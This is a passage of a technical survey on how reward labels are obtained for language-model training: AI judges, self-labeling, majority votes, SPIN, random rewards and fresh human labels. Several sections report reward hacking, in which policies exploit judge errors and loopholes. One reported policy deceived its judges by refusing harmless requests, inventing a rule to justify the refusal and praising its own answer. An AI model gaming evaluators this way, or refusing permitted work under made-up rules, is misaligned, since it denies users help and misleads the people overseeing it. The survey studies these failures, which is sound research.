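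Some apparent self-preference may be ordinary error. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also fail to recognize that its answer is wrong when judging it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines a related bias toward models from the judge's family, adjusting for response quality.

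A judge's general preference for the current policy's model family cancels out when both responses in a training pair come from that policy, though the judge may still favor whichever response is closer to its own style. The family preference doesn't cancel when a pair combines fresh and stored responses, or when the judge evaluates policies trained on different models' text.

### How errors change during training

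Like a frozen reward model, an AI judge may make more errors as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with medical and science rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy against either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three leading models from different companies grade the same responses. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

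With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical prompts and 19–28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving. Errors grew in the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

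The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answers never stated, or credited text that was on topic but lacked the required point.

The judge errors that a policy learns to exploit depend on the policy as well as the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, some of which accept certain empty or meaningless responses as correct. For each kind of bad response, the researchers multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 responses per step, a kind that makes up 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one that makes up only 0.5% and that the judge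 accepts 90% of the time earns about one.

In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in only six. A judge's general accuracy did not reliably predict whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one. The researchers had taught the starting policies to produce these bad responses occasionally, because they were otherwise too rare. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which flaw a policy exploits first than of how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training.

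In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether judges that reason before answering are safer. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained Qwen judges to imitate its scores. Policies trained with judges that answered directly eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges while their scores from the gold judge fell. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though later with larger judges. Policies trained with reasoning judges got high scores from both their own judges and the gold judge.

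But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one of the best-scoring policies had learned to deceive both judges, so the gold judge had failed as a measure of quality. The policy refused harmless requests, invented a rule to justify the refusal, and praised its own response. It also scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Raychev and colleagues had ranked direct-answer judges higher, but their gold judge also answered directly. The gold judge in the Meta study reasoned at length and supplied the reasoning that the smaller judges learned to imitate. In each experiment, the winning judges worked the same way as the gold judge, so errors they shared with it could explain both rankings.

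### Remedies

Rewriting the judge's instructions can fix simple problems. In early tests by Guo and colleagues, the policy learned to continue the conversation by writing a grateful reply from the user. The behavior stopped after they told the judge to count it as unhelpful. Liu and colleagues revised the gold judge's instructions several times, but it still failed to detect their deceptive policy's pattern. Blocking one flaw can also lead to another. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of bad response, the policy learned to exploit a different kind in all four runs.

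In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty also failed to prevent the decline in gold scores. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised the agreement between the two from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but the policy still learned to exploit the 14-billion-parameter judge.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make a rubric harder to exploit by scoring all the responses to a prompt on a random subset of its criteria. A fixed template then won't be scored on the same criteria each time, and this requires no extra calls to the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to test methods for detecting reward hacking by giving a judge known biases and observing when the policy starts to exploit them.

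A stronger judge was the most effective remedy in the Scale AI experiments, but it costs more to run. For developers who must use a weak one, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that requires no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

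A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. Even with the strong judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models asked for an overall verdict preferred the starting one. The trained policy's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but they were also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. To correct this, someone has to notice which qualities the rubric leaves out.

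## Labels obtained without an outside judge

A developer can train on fresh samples without an outside judge by having the policy label its own responses or by deciding in advance which response counts as better. Either way, the labels can contain only information already in the starting model, the earlier training data and the developer's instructions.

| Source of the label | Response treated as better | Main evidence |
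|---|---|---|
| The policy, prompted as a judge | The one it grades higher | Human preferences |
| DPO's implicit reward | The one whose probability earlier training raised more | Human preferences, as predicted by AI judges |
| Agreement among the policy's answers | Any response with the most common final answer | Checkable mathematics and science |
| A fixed assumption | The stored demonstration | Mostly tests with known answers |

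### The policy as its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, taught Llama 2 70B both to answer questions and to grade answers. They started with 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. A model wrote the grades in those examples, and the researchers kept the ones that ranked answers as human annotators had. Each round of self-labeling then had four steps:

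1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy grades each response out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-graded responses form a pair, unless they tie, and the policy trains on the pairs with DPO.

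The updated policy does the writing and grading in the next round, so the judge changes during training, unlike a frozen reward model.

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and to 20.4% after two. These figures are not corrected for length, and the answers became 2.3 times as long, which may explain part of the increase. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later versions.

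The policy also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds. But the grading examples had already raised that agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, so the old human rankings improved the judge far more than self-training did.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same two rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their starting prompts contained too little reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and has the policy judge individual reasoning steps instead.

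### Reusing DPO's implicit reward

A policy trained with DPO can score responses without a judging prompt. Its implicit reward, $\beta h_\pi$, measures how much training raised each response's probability. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this reward to label new pairs. In its method, DICE, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a pair for another round of DPO. The next round's implicit reward compares the new policy with the previous one.

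If a round maximized this reward exactly, with the latest policy as its reference, it would simply repeat the previous change:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

In the three-response example, repeating the first round's change moves the probabilities from 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the same result as halving $\beta$ in the first round. An exact round would therefore only weaken the KL penalty and give any errors in the old labels more influence. In practice, DPO on stored pairs is less exact. Tang and colleagues found that a policy can learn to rank stored responses without writing much better ones. Training on new pairs applies the learned ranking to the responses the policy writes.

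Chen, Liu and colleagues started from two policies trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting policy | Labels for further training | Before | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Old labels on stored pairs | 12.7% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | Policy prompted as judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
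| Zephyr 7B | Implicit reward (DICE) | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | Old labels on stored pairs | 18.2% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | Policy prompted as judge | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | Implicit reward (DICE) | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

DICE also penalized length, because responses chosen by implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those rejected, and mixed old labeled pairs into each round's data. For Zephyr, one round without either correction reached only 13.3%. Adding the length penalty raised this to 18.9%, and adding the old pairs too raised it to 19.0%. Nearly all of the first-round gain therefore depended on the developers' decision to correct for length.

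The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, while an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences agreed on 62.4%. But Lin and colleagues got better policies with labels from an explicit model, so which works better seems to depend on the models and data.

### Agreement among answers

When a question has one right answer, a vote among the policy's own answers can supply the label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on test questions without using the correct answers. The policy writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and others get 0. The policy trains on 32 of the responses with GRPO, and the updated policy writes the responses that determine the next labels.

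Suppose the policy answers two questions. On the first, it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time. On the second, it gives the correct answer 35% of the time and two wrong answers 40% and 25% of the time. Assume the most probable answer always wins the vote, and each round maximizes the reward exactly, with $\beta = 1$ and the latest policy as its reference. Each round then multiplies the winning answer's odds by $e$, about 2.7.

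| Round | Correct on first question | Correct on second question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 43% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 46% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 49% |

Agreement reinforces the correct answer to the first question and a wrong answer to the second. Average accuracy still rises, because the initial votes were right on half the questions, while individual responses were right only 38% of the time.

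Real votes are also noisy. With 64 responses to the first question, the 35% answer gets more votes than the 40% answer about 30% of the time. The reliability of a finite vote differs from prompt to prompt, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* studies this problem for online DPO.

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%.

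If a model learned each question separately, its average accuracy could not exceed that of its initial votes, which is 50% in the example. But on another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an accuracy more than 20 points above that of its initial votes. Training on some questions presumably improved the votes on others.

Zuo and colleagues also explain why training can succeed when many of the voted labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The wrong answers varied, so most differed from the label and correctly received a reward of 0.

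However, this reward accuracy can be misleading. Suppose two of ten responses share a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, and seven of the ten rewards are correct. But both rewarded responses are wrong, and the update makes the correct response less likely. The improvement must come from questions with correct labels, or from habits that help across questions.

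Harder questions gave smaller gains. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

Several later methods try to avoid rewarding popular mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to verify answers, which adds evidence from outside the policy. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers, because the winning answer alone doesn't show whether the vote was close. Neither strong agreement nor the full distribution can reveal an error that the policy makes consistently.

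### Labels fixed by assumption

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) assumes that a stored demonstration is always better than the policy's own response. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes each round as a game in which the new policy learns to tell demonstrations from the previous policy's responses. In practice, the previous policy writes a response to each stored prompt. DPO then trains the new policy with the demonstration as chosen, the response as rejected, and the previous policy as the reference.

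The experiment used 50,000 prompts from a dataset whose demonstrations were written by OpenAI's models, so the "human" responses in the game were also AI-generated. Over four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2.

SPIN assumes that the stored demonstration is better than the policy's response, which limits how far it can improve a policy. In theory, training converges only when the policy's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations. If the policy writes a better response than the stored one, SPIN still labels the stored one as better.

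*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* shows that one version of SPIN is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model simply imitates the demonstrations. This version replaces the logistic loss with a linear one and draws each rejected response from the current policy. With the scaling constant set to 1, its expected gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big].$$

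The left-hand term is the supervised fine-tuning gradient. The right-hand term is exactly zero because probabilities sum to one. Pan and colleagues' analysis of online DPO used the same argument, but their result was an approximation for small $\beta$. The right-hand term has the same form as a REINFORCE update in which every response gets the same reward. Equal rewards don't favor any response over another, so the fresh samples add only noise.

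The original SPIN differs in that it uses a logistic loss and draws its samples from the previous round's policy. At the first update of a round, neither difference changes the average direction, because the samples still match the current policy and the logistic loss gives every pair a weight of one half. Later, the loss gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well, and the samples no longer match the policy, so the right-hand term isn't zero and pushes the policy away from its previous version. Chen, Deng and colleagues chose the logistic loss because nothing would limit this push with a linear one.

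These differences may matter in practice, since the first round of SPIN improved the average score by 2.7 points, while two more passes of supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset improved it by no more than about 1 point.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe self-training as *sharpening*, in which training moves probability toward responses that the model already rates highly. The rating can be a written grade, the share of votes for an answer, or simply the response's log-probability. With log-probability as the reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is

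$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Sharpening can help because a model may rate a response highly but rarely write it. Suppose a model starts 60% of its responses with "After" and 40% with "My". The responses that start with "After" are split equally among ten continuations, so each has a probability of 6%. Of the responses that start with "My", 90% continue the same way, so that response has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at each step would start with "After" and miss the most likely response. Sampling several complete responses and comparing their probabilities would probably find it.

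Finding a model's most likely response can be computationally very hard in general, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. This is a form of the generation-verification gap. Training on the highest-rated samples makes it easier for the model to produce such responses, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the search for every question.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses, using seven models and six tasks. This was often more accurate than picking the most likely token at each step. On a mathematics dataset, one model's correct responses had noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. These tests concern reasoning, and a response's probability may predict what people prefer less well than it predicts correctness.

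Sharpening can't reveal that the model's ratings are wrong. In the three-response example, sharpening with $\beta = 1$ changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the original scores of 0, 1 and 2 are correct, this lowers the average score from 0.50 to 0.24.

Sharpening also needs coverage, because the policy can't learn by imitation from responses it never samples. Huang, Block and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can reduce this requirement by exploring unusual responses. Exploration can find responses the model would rate highly, but the ratings still come from the model itself.

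### How many rounds help

The preference experiments ran for only a few rounds. Yuan and colleagues ran two self-labeling rounds, and both helped. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds with DICE, and their prompted Zephyr judge did best after one round. SPIN, measured mostly on tests with known answers, gained 2.7 points in its first round, 1.3 in its second and about 1.0 in the last two combined. All these results date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

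Work on checkable reasoning in 2025 and 2026 gives more information about when failure occurs than about how many rounds are typical. TTRL updates its votes throughout training, and Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes over MATH-500 and 80 over the smaller AIME set. Some of their runs failed because of unsuitable sampling temperatures or batch sizes, and they expect failure when a model knows too little about the task. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* cites other work documenting failures and collapses.

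The theory suggests why the number varies. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes repeated training in which the reward is the latest policy's log-probability. With $\beta = 1$ and exact optimization, each round squares the previous probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the three-response example, the most common response would rise from 60% to 78% after one round, 94% after two and 99.6% after three. A larger $\beta$ would slow this rise.

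Self-labeling provides little training signal once the policy nearly always gives the same answer. Majority voting then gives every response a reward of 1, and GRPO makes no update because no response beats the average. This is harmless if the answer is right, but further rounds of voting can't correct a wrong one.

### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

A random reward contains no judgment, so it is a useful limiting case for self-labeling. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using GRPO with several kinds of reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

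| What training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| Half of all responses, at random | 21.4 points |
| Any response with a formatted final answer | 13.8 points |

The gains depended strongly on the model family. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. Random or wrong rewards usually left Llama and OLMo models unchanged or made them worse. In these experiments, TTRL also often failed on models outside the Qwen family, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for several Llama and Mistral models.

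Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a behavior they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code, and those answers were more accurate than the rest. Random and wrong rewards raised the share to 90% or more. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

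But random rewards don't favor code, so something else must reinforce it. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so random rewards don't push the model in any particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the reinforcement to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 50% can rise by 10 percentage points, but a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2. They argue that this favors what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and individual runs improved or worsened by chance. In a 2026 revision, they say that the random-reward gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

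Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to data contamination, the presence of test problems in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could do this for any problem on a newer benchmark. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made it worse. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format used in the test.

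The evidence for contamination is good, but the arithmetic test doesn't show that contamination caused the whole effect. Long calculations and competition problems need different skills, so a habit such as code reasoning might help with only one of them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, though it does make its responses less varied. Less variety alone did not guarantee better performance. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain.

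Two studies look more closely at the starting model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies network layers through which training with uninformative rewards seems to activate memorized answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models on random token sequences with random rewards, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem. So a prompt can bring out a useful behavior, and random updates can sometimes reinforce it.

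*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Each explanation may account for part of the effect.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random or wrong rewards as a control in future experiments. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority-vote labels beat random rewards by only 5.7 points on MATH-500, so most of their 27.1-point gain isn't evidence that the votes were informative. These controls all concern mathematics, but a developer could run a similar test for human preferences by randomly choosing the winner of each fresh pair. DPO can't learn from such labels which response is better, so any consistent improvement would have to come from something other than the labels.

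## What fresh human labels add

Only people who read the policy's recent responses can provide new evidence of how people judge those responses. To measure what their judgments add, an experiment has to keep the sampling the same and vary the labels.

In the three-response example, the policy trained at $\beta = 1$ wrote an overrated falsehood 34% of the time, and its average true value was 0.04. Suppose annotators read that response and correct its score from 2 to −1. Multiplying the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^{-1}$ gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum gives the new policy's probabilities of 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03, and its average true value is 0.54.

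In practice, one choice between two responses wouldn't determine the score so exactly. The old scores give the second response a 27% chance of beating the third, and the corrected scores give it 88%. If an annotator picks the second response, the evidence favors the corrected scores by about 3 to 1. After five such comparisons, the evidence typically favors them by about 60 to 1, even allowing for some that go the other way by chance.

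A comparison helps only if it pairs the third response with a different one. That happens 18% of the time when the reference policy writes both responses, and 45% of the time when the badly trained policy does. The difference is far larger in the earlier example, where the reference policy writes a response one time in a million and the trained policy writes it about a tenth of the time. A developer would need about 500,000 labeled pairs from the reference policy to expect one useful comparison, but only about six from the trained policy.

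New human labels can help by increasing the total number of labels or by covering responses from the current policy. Comparing runs with the same total number of labels isolates the second benefit.

### Early tests

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned from their choices. The agents kept producing new behavior throughout training, and annotators normally kept adding labels, though at a falling rate.

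In one variation, the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning, using 700 synthetic labels per robotics task and roughly 5,500 per game. These labels always favored the clip with the higher true reward. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes led to bizarre behavior. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley could go on indefinitely.

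This was a hard test for old labels, because the agents started out acting randomly and the early clips showed little competent play. A language model's starting responses are usually much closer to the ones it writes after training.

Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar comparison with language models and paid annotators. In one arm, annotators judged only the starting model's responses. In the other, they also judged the changing policy's responses during training. Both arms used the same number of labels and trained on fresh samples. Annotators then compared the results.

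| Task | Labels in each arm | Preferred policy with continuing labels | Preferred policy with starting-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of stories | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid continuations of stories | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries, but its detailed results give 64%. Either figure could partly reflect chance, because repeating runs with human annotators was too expensive. On the same Reddit task, for example, a policy trained with 60,000 continuing labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained with 30,000. On the news articles, training with continuing labels scored about 3 points higher on word overlap with human summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be largely noise.

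The researchers suggest that the style tasks gained nothing because those tasks need very little data. Policies trained with 5,000 labels did about as well as those trained with 20,000. They also adjusted the KL penalty on these tasks to keep the policy at a fixed distance from the starting model, which may have kept its responses similar to the labeled ones.

Continuous labeling was hard to run. It linked annotation, reward-model training and policy training in one system, so a bug in any part stopped everything. By the time the annotation company identified a careless annotator, the reward model could already have trained on some of that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, by labeling some responses, fitting the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, and then labeling responses from the new policy.

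### Adding fresh samples, then new labels

D2PO comes close to a full separation of the two ingredients. Singhal and colleagues began with DPO on stored pairs, then added fresh samples labeled by a static reward model, and finally updated the reward model with new labels. They used four tasks with known rewards:

- Unique Nouns counts the different nouns in a 50-token response.
- Word Collector counts how many of 30 common words a response contains.
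- Contrastive Distillation rewards text that a larger language model finds likely and a smaller one finds unlikely.
- Math Expressions subtracts points for errors in a worked calculation.

The table gives the final true reward with 50,000 old labels. Higher is better, including for the negative numbers.

| Training method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
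|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a static reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO with a static reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO used the same loss and the same original labels as ordinary DPO, and did better on every task. PPO beat ordinary DPO on only two tasks. But on Word Collector, even online DPO gained less than one word.

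D2PO adds new labels to online DPO by having a trusted source periodically label a small selection of the policy's response pairs. The reward model trains only on these trusted labels, while the policy trains on them and on the reward model's imputed labels. For each trusted label collected during training, the reward model supplied 16 or 32 imputed ones.

These runs used far fewer trusted labels than the runs in the table, with 1,600 before training and 1,000 to 4,000 during it, but new labels still produced much higher rewards than old ones. On Word Collector, a policy trained directly on 4,000 new labels, without a reward model, scored 16.2, while online DPO with a static reward model scored 7.8 with 50,000 old labels. D2PO, which uses a reward model, scored higher than direct training, so the reward model made the new labels more useful. D2PO also beat direct training on Contrastive Distillation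 and reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns, but it had no clear advantage on Math Expressions.

Singhal and colleagues repeatedly tested the static reward model on pairs from the current policy, and on most tasks its accuracy fell as the policy changed. On some tasks it dropped at times to about 50%, no better than guessing. About half the pairs were then labeled wrongly, and each DPO step on one of those pairs trained the policy to favor the worse response.

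A reward model's accuracy may fall even if its labels aren't out of date, because a policy's responses may become more alike and harder to rank as the policy improves. But on pairs from the D2PO runs, the updated reward model kept its accuracy or improved, while the reward model from the start of training did worse on the same pairs, so harder pairs can't explain the difference. The updated model was also trained on more labels in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the newer labels being recent.

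Reward models may also adapt to new labels faster than implicit rewards do. In a small test, five comparisons from early in a run raised a reward model's accuracy on similar pairs from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation and from 48% to 56.5% on Unique Nouns. DPO's implicit reward did not change on either task, even after 50 comparisons. Singhal and colleagues describe this evidence as initial, and all the accuracies are close to chance.

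The chat results are weaker. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and only 500 new labels from GPT-4, D2PO reached a higher reward than the alternatives. It also did better when Eurus, a reward model, was the trusted source. But on AlpacaEval 2, Singhal and colleagues found no consistent pattern. They suggest that their trusted sources and the benchmark score responses by different criteria.

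### Labeling in rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated batches of labels eliminate overoptimization or only delay it. Each of their four rounds had these steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labels the pairs.
3. The researchers train a new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters.
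4. They train a 410-million-parameter policy against it with PPO.

The KL penalty was very weak, so the policy could move far enough to exploit the reward model's errors. The next batch of labels then covered the responses that had exploited them.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL passed about 200 and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high KL. The gap between imputed and gold scores narrowed with each round, but more slowly after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design the researchers tried.

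The best approach trained each reward model on all the labels collected so far, so the fourth had four times as many labels as the first, and its advantage came partly from quantity. A more informative version used only the newest batch, which kept the number of labels the same in every round while the responses came from a more recent policy. This version also did much better than the first round, which suggests that labeling a more recent policy's responses helps even when the number of labels doesn't grow. Wolf and colleagues didn't test a reward model with four batches of labels on the starting policy's responses, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from more labels and how much from newer responses.

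New labels didn't always repair a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the last policy instead of restarting from the original model, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of variety. A corrected reward model can reward better responses only if the policy still generates some.

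Restarting avoids this problem, but it discards the policy training from earlier rounds. Starting partway between the old and new policies worked better than continuing, especially with the larger reward model, but it couldn't recover runs that had overoptimized badly.

### Fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000

Asghari and colleagues reported the largest savings in labels among these experiments. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two responses for each. Their full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. That baseline, described earlier, already trains on fresh samples.

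A large reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the annotators. It sampled its labels according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so they were noisy. The experiment compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Responses the simulated annotators compare | When new labels affect training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from the starting policy | Once, before policy training |
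| Periodic RLHF | Two from the policy of the previous period | After every 25,600 choices |
| Online RLHF | Two at random from 16 by the current policy | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | The most informative two of 16 by the current policy | After every 64 choices |

All three alternatives beat offline RLHF, with information-directed exploration ahead by the widest margin. The tenfold saving applies only to information-directed exploration, which combines several changes.

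Comparing offline with periodic RLHF mainly tests the value of labeling more recent outputs. Both methods update the policy in the same way, but in periodic RLHF the simulated annotators label responses from later policies. Training also restarts from the original models in each period, as in the best version of Wolf and colleagues' method.

Moving from periodic to online RLHF lets new labels affect training sooner. It also saves a lot of computation by replacing repeated retraining with continuous small updates. But the offline and periodic versions train on a random pair of responses to each prompt, while the online version also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses. Some of the online version's improvement could therefore come from choosing among more samples, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the benefit of newer labels.

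Online RLHF also depends on what Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the update before regularization is

$$\Big(p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted chance that $y$ wins and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Training uses each pair in both orders. If $y$ has a 90% chance of winning, the two responses get weights of 0.4 and −0.4 without the nudge. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the weights are 0.45 and −0.35, so the update raises the better response slightly more and lowers the worse one slightly less.

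Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy prevented the collapse but gave a lower win rate. The nudge contains no information about preferences, so its benefit doesn't come from new labels, although using new labels continuously may require it. As in the analysis of SPIN, adding a constant to every weight has no average effect if the responses are ordinary samples from the policy. Here, training selects responses by score and samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step, so the average effect can be nonzero.

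Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the new choices, without a reward model. The best result from this approach was somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF. This agrees with the D2PO finding that a reward model makes each new label more useful.

They project that at larger scale, one million labels would match offline RLHF on one billion, a 1,000-fold reduction. This projection extrapolates from curves fitted to the measured win rates. It is much less certain than the tenfold figure because the offline curve would have to keep its shape for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used.

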